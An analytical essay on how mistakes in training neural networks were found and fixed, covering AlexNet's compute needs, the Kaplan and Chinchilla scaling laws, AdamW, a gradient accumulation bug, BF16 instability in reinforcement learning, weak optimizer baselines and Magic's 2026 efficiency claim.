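*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) described AlexNet, a convolutional network with 60 million weights, trained on about 1.2 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 categories. In that year's ImageNet contest, each program made five guesses per photograph. The AlexNet entry, which averaged the predictions of several networks, missed the correct label for 15.3% of photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

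AlexNet combined several recent methods. It used rectified units, which learned six times as fast as tanh units in a test on a smaller network. Random crops and mirror images produced more training examples from the same photographs, and dropout limited overfitting but roughly doubled the number of training steps. Krizhevsky and colleagues split the network between two graphics cards because it did not fit in one card's 3 gigabytes of memory. Training on the two cards took five to six days.

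However, they gave the starting weights a standard deviation of 0.01 in every layer, regardless of the number of inputs, which broke the rule for rectified units. n × v was about 0.04 in the first layer and 0.9 in the layer with the most inputs, when it should have been 2. They partly made up for this by adding a constant of 1 to the input of the units in most hidden layers, so that these units started out active. AlexNet therefore succeeded with one of Hinton's four problems only half solved. Better starting weights might have shortened its training, but a network with eight layers of weights could evidently learn without them.

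### AlexNet on the machines of 1995

AlexNet's forward and backward passes together take about 4.35 billion FLOP per image. Training made ninety passes through 1.2 million images, or 108 million image presentations, so the whole run took about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. To finish in five or six days, the two cards had to perform about a trillion FLOP per second.

LeCun's 1989 workstation ran at only about 250,000 FLOP per second on his network, judging by the network's size and the three days of training. AlexNet's graphics cards were four million times faster, which agrees with Hinton's "millions". They were about 10,000 times faster than a fast processor of 1995, which is closer to the "thousands" in his other lecture.

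The 1995 figures come from TOP500 (1995), a ranking of the world's fastest computers. The fastest was the Numerical Wind Tunnel at Japan's National Aerospace Laboratory, with 170 billion FLOP per second. A Cray T3D with 1,024 processors reached 100.5 billion, or about 0.1 billion per processor. Fast workstations used chips from the same family, so one processor can stand in for a workstation here.

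| Training run | Compute (FLOP) | One T3D processor | Numerical Wind Tunnel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cireşan and colleagues' digit network, to an error below 1% | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 2 weeks | 13 minutes |
| The same network, to an error of 0.35% | at least 6 × 10¹⁵ | 2 years | 10 hours |
| AlexNet | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | 150 years | 32 days |
| AlexNet's accuracy with the most efficient method of 2019 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 3.5 years | 17 hours |

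The last row uses the 44-fold efficiency gain that Hernandez and Brown measured for the period from 2012 to 2019. Even with those later inventions, a researcher with a workstation could not have matched AlexNet's accuracy. The researcher could have trained a network to read digits with an error below 1%, but other methods also achieved that by 1998, so it would probably have persuaded few people.

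Training AlexNet looks possible on the fastest supercomputer, but 32 days is an optimistic estimate. It assumes that training would have run as fast as the machine did when solving a large system of equations for the ranking. The laboratory used the machine for fluid dynamics, on which it sustained close to 100 billion FLOP per second, according to TOP500. At that speed, training would have taken 54 days. Each processor board had 256 megabytes of memory, and AlexNet's weights alone take up about 240. Programmers would have had to divide the network among many boards, and exchanging data between them would have slowed training further.

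The photographs were a separate obstacle. The makers of ImageNet collected images from the web and paid people online to label them, and neither was practical on that scale in 1995. At the resolution AlexNet used, the uncompressed training set takes up about 236 gigabytes, more than six times the Numerical Wind Tunnel's memory.

A single run would not have been enough either, because nobody knew the right design. If finding it had taken 50 full-size attempts (an invented number), the attempts would have taken the world's fastest computer more than four years.

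### Too little compute, or too little interest?

These figures support the view that compute was the main limit and that the fixes followed once experiments became practical to run. Most of the fixes arrived between 2006 and 2015, as people became able to train networks deep enough to expose the flaws. LeCun (2019), in *Deep Learning Hardware*, writes that the available hardware and software greatly influenced progress in neural networks. In a forum post, *nature of progress in deep learning*, Karpathy asked what could have brought about AlexNet ten years earlier. He found it hard to name any single thing and pointed to large organizations gradually improving the shared software and hardware.

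Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, puts more weight on neglect in *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*. He argues that a general method such as a neural network does worst when computers are weak and data is scarce, so researchers get better results by building their own knowledge into a narrower method. Funding then goes to the narrower method, and few people work on the general one or believe projections of what it could do with more compute. Meanwhile hardware keeps getting cheaper, until someone with almost no funding can try many designs on a single graphics chip and produce a result that nobody can dismiss. Progress then looks sudden, although with the right techniques it would have been gradual from the 1980s on.

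Gwern also describes a catch-22 in which researchers could have run impressive demonstrations on the supercomputers of the time if they had known the right techniques, but finding those techniques required many failed attempts on the same machines. According to Gwern's 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the roboticist Hans Moravec foresaw part of this in 1998. Moravec expected powerful enough supercomputers to exist long before AI researchers could use them, because their owners would reserve them for work such as physics simulations. He thought AI would have to wait for machines costing about $1,000. AlexNet used two graphics cards with a launch price of $500 each.

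There is good evidence that many researchers had little faith in the approach. In 1995 Vladimir Vapnik, the leading proponent of a rival method called support vector machines, bet that by 2005 nobody would be using large networks trained with backpropagation. But it was reasonable to prefer his method at the time, because it needed less expertise, gave repeatable results and had a better theory behind it. Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's creators, has said that besides data and compute, people needed the "conviction" that combining them with existing ideas would work.

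How long neglect delayed progress depends on when cheap hardware became good enough. Until 2007, programmers using graphics chips had to express their calculations as graphics operations. The card that Cireşan and colleagues used in 2010 performed about 30 billion FLOP per second on their network. At that rate, training AlexNet would have taken six months. Processing images in batches would have shortened this considerably, though the network would have needed several such cards to have enough memory. The ImageNet contest began in 2010. Cheap hardware was therefore usable perhaps two to five years before AlexNet, far less than the 17 years that had passed since 1995.

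Gwern does not claim that the whole delay was avoidable. He writes that the compute was not available, and that discovering backpropagation or convolutional networks earlier would have made little difference. He notes that researchers had introduced residual connections in the 1980s, to no effect. In a footnote to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, he goes further and writes that the world's computing resources and science budgets could have produced GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, "decades ago". That is wrong for the 1990s. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which would have taken the Numerical Wind Tunnel almost 60,000 years, or a thousand such machines almost 60 years.

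### What each account predicts about the next flaw

If compute was the main limit, the next large correction should come soon after some group first has enough compute to run the experiments that reveal the flaw. It would probably come from a well-funded laboratory and concern a choice that does little harm in small networks. Several groups might find it around the same time. The gain would be modest at first and grow with the size of training runs, because there would be no large stock of hardware that could already have been running the corrected method for years.

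If an inefficiency has persisted through neglect, we would expect the correction to come from an unfashionable method, on hardware that many people had owned for years. The jump would be abrupt, because others could immediately run the method on computers thousands of times larger than the one first used to demonstrate it. Chips designed around today's networks make this somewhat more likely, because they make methods that don't suit them harder to try. Afterward, we could judge whether neglect or limited compute had caused the delay by estimating how many years earlier the decisive experiment could have been run for the same money, with the data that existed then. A gap of ten years would suggest neglect, while a gap of a few months would suggest that compute was the limit.

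## How did language models come to be trained with too little data for their size?

The best-documented mistake in training language models was in how developers split a fixed compute budget between model size and training text. It was harder to notice than the flaws of earlier decades, which often kept a network from learning at all, because every model built this way worked and larger ones kept setting records.

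In January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, advised developers to put most additional compute into model size. In 2022, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, found in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. This rule is named after Chinchilla, the model they trained to test it.

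### Two rules for spending compute

Kaplan and colleagues were themselves correcting an inefficient habit, because researchers usually trained a model until its loss had almost stopped falling. A larger model learns more from each token, and Kaplan's team calculated that a model 2.7 times larger, stopped early, would reach the same loss with 65% less compute. They wrote that "big models may be more important than big data" and fitted a rule for larger budgets, in which the best number of weights grows as compute to the power 0.73 and the number of tokens as compute to the power 0.27.

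In the rule that Hoffmann and colleagues found, both powers are about 0.5. The two rules drift far apart as budgets grow.

| With 1,000 times more compute | Weights | Tokens | Tokens per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan scaling | 155 times more | 6.5 times more | fall 24-fold |
| Chinchilla scaling | 32 times more | 32 times more | stay the same |

*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian et al., 2024) reports that Kaplan's rule influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per weight. The later Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion weights and trained on 270 billion tokens, about half a token per weight. Under Chinchilla scaling, which works out to about 20 tokens per weight, a model of GPT-3's size would have needed 3.7 trillion tokens and 12 times the compute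 that GPT-3 received.

### Finding the best split

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion weights, and fitted the formula L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β to the results. They obtained

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens. Training compute C is about 6 × N × D, so D = C/(6N). Putting this into the formula leaves N as the only unknown:

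L = E + A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β

As N rises, the size term A/N^α shrinks and the data term grows, because a larger model leaves less compute for text. The loss is lowest where a small increase in N lowers one term exactly as much as it raises the other. Setting the derivative to zero shows that this happens when α times the size term equals β times the data term. Solving for N gives

N = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)) × (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

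The best model size therefore grows as compute to the power β/(α+β), and the best amount of data as compute to the power α/(α+β). If α and β were equal, both powers would be 0.5. The fitted values give 0.46 for size and 0.54 for data.

Gopher, DeepMind's largest model at the time, had 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives it a size term of 0.05 and a data term of 0.22. So about four fifths of the loss that could still be removed came from too little training text, and making the model larger could have removed only the remaining fifth.

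Hoffmann and colleagues also estimated the powers in two ways that didn't use the formula. In one, they trained models of many sizes at each of nine fixed compute budgets and looked for the size with the lowest loss at each budget. This gave a power of 0.49 for model size. In the other, they trained each model size for several different lengths and recorded the best result at each level of compute, which gave a power of 0.50.

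### Gopher against Chinchilla

Hoffmann and colleagues tested the prediction by training Chinchilla, a model a quarter of Gopher's size, with the same amount of compute, 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP. Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

| Test | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |
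| RACE-h (reading comprehension) | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| LAMBADA (guessing the last word of a passage) | 74.5% | 77.4% |

Chinchilla did worse than Gopher on only four MMLU subjects and four BIG-bench tasks. Its MMLU score was higher than the 63.4% that a group of forecasters had expected from the best model of June 2023, more than a year after Chinchilla. Because it was smaller than Gopher, it used about a quarter as much compute for each token it processed after training.

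The two models differed in more than the split. Chinchilla also used AdamW, an improved version of the Adam optimizer, and kept a more precise copy of its weights during training. On a model with 680 million weights, these two changes alone clearly lowered the loss. Chinchilla was also trained on more than four times as much text, so its training data was more likely to include some of the test material. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore put less emphasis on tests that measure how well a model predicts published text.

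They ran a cleaner comparison at 10²¹ FLOP. The best model for that budget had 4.68 billion weights by Kaplan's rule and 2.86 billion by their own. They trained one model close to each size with the same settings, and the smaller one ended with the lower loss. But this budget was almost 600 times smaller than Gopher's, and Gopher and Chinchilla were the only comparable pair at large scale.

### Why Kaplan's power was too high

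Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the learning rate had skewed Kaplan and colleagues' results. Developers usually raise the learning rate over the first steps of training and then lower it gradually until the end. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for all their runs, so when they judged a model partway through, its learning rate was still high and its loss was higher than it would have been at the end of a shorter schedule.

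Porian and colleagues tested this explanation with more than 900 training runs. They first reproduced Kaplan's method, then corrected one feature after another. The table gives their results on one of two collections of web text, and results on the other were similar.

| Method | Power for model size |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's method, reproduced | 0.84 |
| Counting the compute of the last layer | 0.71 |
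| Shortening the warmup for small models | 0.60 |
| Matching the learning rate schedule to each run | 0.57 |
| Tuning other training settings for each model size, with a constant learning rate after warmup | 0.50 |

The starting value is above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues had measured 0.88 and then lowered it to allow for an unsuitable batch size.

The largest single correction concerned which weights to count. Kaplan and colleagues left out the weights that turn tokens into internal numbers and those in the last layer that turn internal numbers back into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. They did so because the trends looked cleaner without them. These weights hardly matter in a large model, but they make up most of a small one.

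*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) works out how this distorts the result. By its formula, a model with 1 million counted weights has about 5.7 million in all, while a model with 1 billion counted weights has about 1.05 billion. The counted size grows 1,000-fold but the true size grows only about 180-fold, so model size seems to grow much faster with compute than it does. Pearce and Song assumed the Chinchilla formula was correct and used it to simulate training runs at the sizes Kaplan and colleagues had studied, leaving out the same weights. They got a power of 0.74 to 0.78, close to Kaplan's 0.73. They also trained five tiny models and found a power of 0.49 when they counted all the weights and 0.74 when they didn't.

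The learning-rate warmup distorted estimates of how much text models needed. It lasted 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, for every model. The smallest models would have done best with less text than that, but they had to keep training until the learning rate reached its full value. Small models therefore appeared to need a lot of text, and the amount needed appeared to grow slowly with model size.

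Hoffmann and colleagues were right about the best split between model size and data, but mostly wrong about why Kaplan's differed. They had proposed matching the learning-rate schedule to each run, but this moved the power by only 0.03. Porian and colleagues then reached 0.50 without lowering the learning rate during training.

### An error in Chinchilla's own fit

The Chinchilla formula also contained a mistake. Its exponent of 0.46 differed slightly from the results of the other two methods, and Hoffmann and colleagues gave it a range of only 0.454 to 0.455, implausibly narrow for a few hundred training runs. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reconstructed part of their data, repeated the fit, and found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. Rounding the published constants had added to the error.

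Pearce and Song list the corrected constants, which give a power of 0.51. For a compute budget as large as Gopher's, the correction changes the best model from one with 40 billion weights trained on 2.4 trillion tokens to one with 72 billion weights trained on 1.3 trillion tokens, which is almost exactly the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built. The correction therefore strengthened their main conclusion, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found the practical advice robust.

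The shape of the formula is less certain. Chinchilla's adds separate terms for size and data, while Kaplan's adds the two terms and then raises the sum to a power. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula that draws on both and that predicted losses more accurately than Chinchilla's in most of the reported comparisons.

### What the wrong split cost

The last two columns of this table give the formula's estimate of how many times more compute each split uses than the best split would need to reach the same predicted loss. In the first three rows, the split follows Kaplan's rule as Hoffmann and colleagues applied it in their test at 10²¹ FLOP.

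| Compute and split | Weights | Tokens | Excess factor, original constants | Excess factor, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ FLOP, Kaplan's rule | 4.7 billion | 36 billion | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 10²² FLOP, Kaplan's rule | 25 billion | 66 billion | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Gopher's budget, Kaplan's rule | 485 billion | 198 billion | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| Gopher as built | 280 billion | 300 billion | 3.1 | 2.0 |

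Gopher and GPT-3 were both much smaller than Kaplan's rule would have made them. Their developers followed the general advice to build large models but did not apply the formula exactly, so they lost less efficiency than they otherwise would have. The estimate of two to three for Gopher falls within Ho and colleagues' range of two to four. Even a developer who had followed the rule exactly at Gopher's budget would have gained less than tenfold from the correction.

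In their wider study of where efficiency gains came from, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the correction yielded a 3.7-fold gain at a budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they take as typical of notable models in 2023. They assume that the Chinchilla law is true and that developers had been following Kaplan's rule, though they acknowledge that outsiders don't know which recipe was used for many models. The method behind the table gives a gain of only 1.5 to 1.9 times at that budget. The estimate depends heavily on the choice of constants and on how one turns Kaplan's rule into a particular model.

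### Why nobody noticed sooner

At the scale of Kaplan's experiments, a poor split wasted very little compute. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that a model could have from 0.6 to 2.2 times the best number of weights and need only 20% more compute. Many of their models had fewer than 100 million weights, and at such sizes the two rules recommend similar splits. Developers of larger models then mostly trained them on about 300 billion tokens, whatever the model's size, so their results could not show what more text would have done.

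Kaplan and colleagues' paper contained two hints that something was wrong. It cited a 2017 finding by Joel Hestness and colleagues that data should grow faster than model size, the opposite of its own result. It also noted that its formulas contradicted each other at large scale, where one predicted a lower loss than another allowed for so little text. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that this would happen at around 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, a trillion weights and a trillion tokens, to within a factor of ten. They thought that scale was still many orders of magnitude away, and suggested that it might be where a model has learned all it can from text. Within two years, training Gopher had used two thirds of that compute.

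Another obstacle was the compute needed for a convincing test. Training Chinchilla took as much compute as training Gopher, and few laboratories could spare that much for a second run to check a rule that appeared to work. Correcting the power took far less. The largest budget in Porian and colleagues' grid was 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a twenty-thousandth of Gopher's, and they still found a power of 0.50. Their search for good settings at each model size used about as much compute as the experiment that measured the power. Kaplan and colleagues had enough compute to do this in 2020, so a shortage of compute can't fully explain the 26-month delay. They had even listed among their caveats that they might have failed to tune some important setting and that they had not tried higher learning rates for short runs.

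### Training past the optimum

Chinchilla scaling gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but developers also have to pay to run the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how developers now train small models on far more than 20 tokens per weight to make them cheap to run.

By the corrected formula, a model with 35 billion weights, half as many as Chinchilla, could reach the same loss as Chinchilla if it trained on about 3.6 trillion tokens, or just over 100 per weight. Training it would take about 30% more compute, but at two FLOP per weight, it would then use 70 billion fewer FLOP for every token it processed. After about 2.5 trillion tokens of use, those savings would offset the extra training compute. A developer who expects heavy use should therefore choose a smaller model and more text than Chinchilla scaling recommends, and so move even further from Kaplan's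 advice.

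## Are costly mistakes still found in the way networks are trained?

Researchers still find such mistakes, though none of the recent ones is as serious as the flaws that kept deep networks from learning before 2010. When researchers have measured the gain from fixing one, it has usually been about a factor of two. Some fixes made training stable where it used to collapse, and a multiplier doesn't describe that improvement well.

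Developers have chosen poor settings for the transformer more than once, although some apparent breakthroughs only looked like improvements because the baseline was badly tuned. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* counts only one exception, the wrong split between model size and data, and argues that the settings have otherwise always been roughly optimal because everyone knows that tuning matters.

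### Models that stopped training too early

BERT, which Google released in 2018, learned by filling in words hidden from a passage and soon became a standard model for analyzing text. In 2019 Yinhan Liu and colleagues repeated its training in *RoBERTa* and concluded that BERT was badly undertrained. They kept its design but used much larger batches, hid different words each time they reused a passage, and dropped a second exercise in which BERT judged whether two passages belonged together. On a test of logical inference, accuracy rose from 86.6% to 89.0% with roughly the same text, and to 90.2% with ten times as much text and longer training. The retrained model matched or exceeded several newer designs that had beaten BERT.

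This was only partly an efficiency gain, because even the first of those results took about three times as many training examples as BERT. The mistake was judging the design by a training run that ended too soon.

Ross Wightman, Hugo Touvron and Hervé Jégou did the same for image classifiers in *ResNet strikes back* (2021). They retrained a 50-layer residual network from 2015 with newer methods and raised its accuracy on ImageNet from about 76% to 80.4% without extra images. That took 600 passes through the data instead of about 90. A shorter version, with 100 passes over smaller images, reached 78.1% with less compute than the original recipe. They also trained a transformer of similar size, and which network was more accurate depended on whether both were trained with the residual network's recipe or the transformer's.

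### Weight decay

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step to limit overfitting. With plain gradient descent, a loss term that penalizes large weights has the same effect, and most software implemented weight decay this way. In 2017 Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter pointed out that the two methods are not equivalent under the Adam optimizer.

Adam divides each weight's correction by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. If the penalty is part of the gradient, Adam divides the penalty as well. A weight whose gradients are typically around 10 then shrinks a hundred times more slowly than an equal weight whose gradients are around 0.1, which nobody had intended. Their corrected version, AdamW, changes a weight w at each step as follows:

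w ← w − η × m/(√v + ε) − η × λ × w

Here η is the learning rate, m is a running average of the gradient, √v is the gradient's typical size, ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and λ is the strength of the weight decay. The decay term is now outside the division. On image classification, this change cut test errors by up to 15% without using more compute, and AdamW became the standard method for training language models.

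Developers still set λ by habit, and many use 0.1, the value from GPT-3. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) tested that value for a developer who has plenty of compute but little text. They cite estimates that the compute used for pretraining grows fourfold a year, while the text on the web grows by only 3%.

They trained models on just 200 million tokens, repeated many times. With the usual settings, a model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million, because it overfitted. They then tuned the learning rate, number of passes and weight decay together, changing one at a time until no single change helped.

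| Weights | Passes through the data | Best weight decay (usual value 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 16 | 0.8 |
| 300 million | 16 | 1.6 |
| 600 million | 8 | 3.2 |
| 1.4 billion | 8 | 3.2 |

With these settings, larger models were always better. The usual recipe would have needed 2.09 times as much text to match the loss of the largest model. Kim and colleagues estimate by extrapolation that this factor would be 2.29 for an infinitely large model.

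The gain is in sample efficiency, and it requires much more compute. Training a model with 1.4 billion weights for eight passes over 200 million tokens takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly 1,100 times the compute of a Chinchilla-optimal run on the same tokens. The method is a poor choice for a developer that still has unused text.

*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) compares the usual weight decay of 0.1 with a stronger setting of 1.0, across the same range of model sizes and amounts of data. When the models read each text only once, 1.0 gave a higher loss at every compute budget. When they repeated a fixed 250 million tokens, 0.1 gave a lower loss on small budgets and 1.0 did on large ones. NVIDIA's *Stage 0*, a recent recipe for training on 25 trillion tokens, uses 0.1, and these results give no reason to call that a mistake. The usual value becomes inefficient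 as compute outgrows the supply of text, much as Kaplan's rule became inefficient only in large training runs.

### An averaging error in training software

A large batch often needs more memory than a chip has. With gradient accumulation, the program splits the batch into pieces, adds up their gradients and changes the weights once at the end. Four pieces of 8 examples each should give exactly the same result as one batch of 32, as *PyTorch, Gradient Accumulation, and the dreaded lack of reproducability* (2024) explains.

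Gradient accumulation, which processes a large batch of training data in smaller pieces, should give the same results as processing the whole batch at once, but in October 2024 a user found that it did not. Unsloth, which makes software for training language models, described the fault and a fix in *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024). A day later Hugging Face confirmed in *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024) that the fault affected its own widely used training library.

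The programs computed the average loss per token within each piece and then averaged those averages. Suppose one piece has 10 tokens to predict and another has 90. Each token should count for 1/100 of the loss. In the average of averages, a token in the short piece counts for 1/20 and a token in the long piece for 1/180, so each token in the short piece has nine times the influence of one in the long piece. The fix is to add up the losses of all the tokens and divide by the total number of tokens.

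Unsloth wrote that the error harmed everyone's training runs, which is too broad. The two calculations agree when every piece has the same number of tokens to predict, and this is often true in pretraining, where developers pack text into sequences of equal length. The error mattered most in fine-tuning, where examples differ in length. The model still learned despite the distorted loss, so users could see the error only by comparing two runs that should have been identical. None of these accounts reports a gain in compute.

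Accumulation may be a habit that comes from a bad setting. Developers use it partly because they believe that small batches make training unstable. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* attributes much of this instability to the running average v in Adam's formula. With a common setting, Adam keeps 95% of the old average at each step, so an example's influence falls by half after about 14 steps. With 512 sequences in a batch, that is about 7,000 sequences. With one sequence in a batch, it is only 14, and the average becomes very noisy. To keep the halving point near 7,000 sequences, Adam has to keep 99.99% of the old average at each step. With that kind of adjustment, training was stable even with batches of one. The practical gain is limited because tiny batches leave a chip partly idle.

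### A number format that destabilized reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is now a common late stage in training language models. The model writes answers to problems, a program scores them, and training makes the better answers more likely. Usually one program generates the text quickly and a separate one computes the gradients. Both use the same weights and should assign every token the same probability. But they do the arithmetic differently, so their rounding errors differ, and the gradient is computed for a slightly different model from the one that wrote the answers. Such training often collapsed partway through, and researchers responded with increasingly elaborate algorithms.

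Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, traced the problem to the number format. BF16 and FP16 both store a number in 16 bits, but BF16 uses more of them for range and fewer for precision. The next number above 1 is 1.0078 in BF16 and 1.00098 in FP16, while the largest number is about 3 × 10³⁸ in BF16 and about 66,000 in FP16. BF16 became the default for pretraining because its wide range keeps very small gradients from turning into zero, and developers kept using it for reinforcement learning. By that stage the numbers inside the model have settled into a known range, so precision matters more.

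Small differences add up over a long answer. If the two programs' probabilities differed by a hypothetical 0.1% on every token, always in the same direction, their probabilities for a 1,000-token answer would differ by a factor of 2.7. In the tests by Qi and colleagues, the mismatch over whole answers was about 24 times smaller with FP16.

One comparison of training methods used 1,460 math problems that a model with 1.5 billion weights already solved in 20% to 80% of its attempts. A sound method should bring the model close to 100% on these problems.

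| Format | Correction for the mismatch | Best accuracy on the training problems | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | None (a standard algorithm) | 73% or 84%, depending on the software | Collapsed |
| BF16 | Token by token | 82% or 88% | Collapsed |
| BF16 | For each whole answer | 95% | Stable but slow |
| FP16 | For each whole answer, with the simplest algorithm | 99% | Stable and fast |

With FP16, the differences between the algorithms almost disappeared. Much of the work on better algorithms had apparently been compensating for rounding errors. Testing a finished model would not have exposed the fault, because the number format makes little difference once training is over. On one set of competition problems, the same model scored 29.9% in BF16 and 30.9% in FP16.

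FP16 also removes the need for corrections that add about 25% to the compute used in training. Qi and colleagues saw the same advantage in an ordinary model with 14 billion weights and a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion. They ran all these tests themselves, and they warn that the largest models might produce numbers too big for FP16.

### When the baseline is the mistake

An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Researchers have proposed many optimizers that they claim train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, yet most developers have kept using AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) attributes many of these claims to poor tuning of AdamW. Several of the papers had taken AdamW's settings from the GPT-3 recipe, whose learning rate was much too low for the small models they tested.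 Correcting the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with about 100 million weights. Researchers who tuned a new optimizer but not AdamW could therefore report a doubling in speed without having improved on AdamW.

Wen and colleagues then tuned AdamW and ten rivals with equal care. Using the same settings for every optimizer would also have been unfair, because the best weight decay was about 0.6 for one rival and 0.1 for AdamW. The researchers trained models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights on one to eight times as much text as Chinchilla scaling recommends. They measured the speed-up in the same way as a compute-equivalent gain, but in tokens instead of FLOP.

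In the main comparison, with models of up to about half a billion weights, no rival had more than a 1.4-fold advantage over AdamW. The best ones, including Muon and Soap, adjust a layer's table of weights as a whole instead of treating each weight separately. Their advantage shrank from about 1.3 or 1.4 in the smallest models to 1.1 at 1.2 billion weights. Soap's developers had tuned AdamW separately in their own tests, and their claim of 1.4 came closest to the measured value.

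Using 1.1 times fewer tokens saves even less compute, because the extra arithmetic in these methods can increase the compute per step by as much as 10%. At 1.2 billion weights, the model trained with Muon averaged 66.98% on ten standard tests, and the one trained with AdamW averaged 67.15%. In the trend that Wen and colleagues fitted, Muon falls slightly behind AdamW at 7 billion weights.

That last step is an extrapolation, and practice at large scale suggests the opposite. Kimi K2, a large open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, used a version of Muon, and so did the models in *DeepSeek-V4*, whose developers chose it partly for faster training. A forum comment titled *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* estimates Muon's gain at about a factor of two. Another careful benchmark, published around the same time as Wen and colleagues', ranked other optimizers above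 Muon, probably because it used much smaller batches. There is strong evidence that many of the published doublings came from weak baselines, but much weaker evidence about how much Muon helps in a model with a trillion weights.

A baseline can also be weak even when its settings are properly tuned. The developers of an optimizer called Sophia had tuned AdamW's learning rate properly, but their program did not fully shuffle the training text, and in that setup AdamW worked best with an unusually low learning rate. With shuffled text, Wen and colleagues found no significant gain from Sophia in models under half a billion weights. Comparisons made partway through training may also be misleading, because the loss curves of two optimizers can cross as the learning rate falls.

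Kim and colleagues' paper contains an example of such a mistake. They continued training an existing model on 4 billion tokens of mathematics, and an average over eight such models scored 40.6% on math tests. A model trained on all 73 billion tokens scored 39.2%. But this larger run used an earlier team's settings, and smaller batches alone had raised the score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%. Some of the apparent reduction in the text needed must therefore come from the larger run's settings.

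### Magic's claim of a fiftyfold gain

In September 2026 Magic, an AI programming company, announced a much larger gain. According to Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), its recipe matched V4 Pro Base, a leading open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with about 50 times fewer FLOP.

The sizes of the two runs are consistent. V4 Pro uses 49 billion weights for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*. At six FLOP per weight per token, its training took 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A fiftieth of that is about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, a little over half the compute used to train GPT-3, and Magic puts the cost at about $500,000.

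Magic measured the loss in bits per byte, the number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using a model's predictions. It trained a series of models, fitted a scaling law and calculated how much compute its recipe would need to reach each rival's loss. The table shows each rival's actual compute as a multiple of that amount.

| Test text | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Kimi K2 | NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Ultra |
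|---|---|---|---|
| Private computer code | 48 | 31 | 47 |
| Recent research papers, all fields | 45 | 41 | 35 |
| Computer science papers | 120 | 108 | 69 |
| Mathematics papers | 21 | 16 | 22 |
| Worked solutions to math problems | 127 | 58 | 15 |

Against V4 Pro alone, the multiplier ranges from 21 to 127, so "50 times" is accurate for only some kinds of text. Kimi K3, another language model, wrote the worked solutions. Training on similar text would make them easier to predict, which may be why Nemotron did so much better on them than V4 Pro.

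Ten times more compute lowered the loss of Magic's model on private code by only 4%, from 0.202 to 0.194. A 1% error in the measured loss would therefore change the multiplier by a factor of about 1.8. However, Magic computed its rivals' scores with two programs on two kinds of chip, found faults in some of the software, and had an outside company, Fireworks, verify the scores.

A harder problem is that DeepSeek did not aim for the lowest loss its training compute could reach. It trained V4 Pro on about 670 tokens per active weight, far more than the 20 used in Chinchilla scaling, because a higher ratio makes a model cheaper to run. For an ordinary model, the corrected Chinchilla formula implies that training at this ratio takes about three times as much compute as training at the best ratio to reach the same loss. The formula may not hold for a mixture-of-experts model like V4 Pro. If it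 did, the 48-fold gain on code would shrink to 16-fold.

Some known recipes are also more efficient than the rivals. Magic itself says published results indicate that Kimi K3 is 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2, and Meta's Muse Spark 3.3 times. If those gains carry over to code, Magic's advantage there falls from 31 times to between 9 and 12 times.

Part of what remains comes from the choice of training text. Magic wants a model for programming and AI research, and gives low priority to subjects such as local news, sports and facts about famous people. Training on more code and less news lowers the loss on code even if the learning method stays the same. This saves compute for a company that sells programming tools, but the model may need more compute than its rivals to do equally well on news.

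Magic started with a few ambitious ideas, but it attributes the gain to the combined effect of tens of changes to the model's design, optimizer, training objective and data. Thirty changes that each improved efficiency by 14% would together produce a gain of about 50 times. Magic's first attempts at larger runs kept failing, and it had to find bugs, fix low-precision arithmetic and work out how settings should change with scale before other improvements could help.

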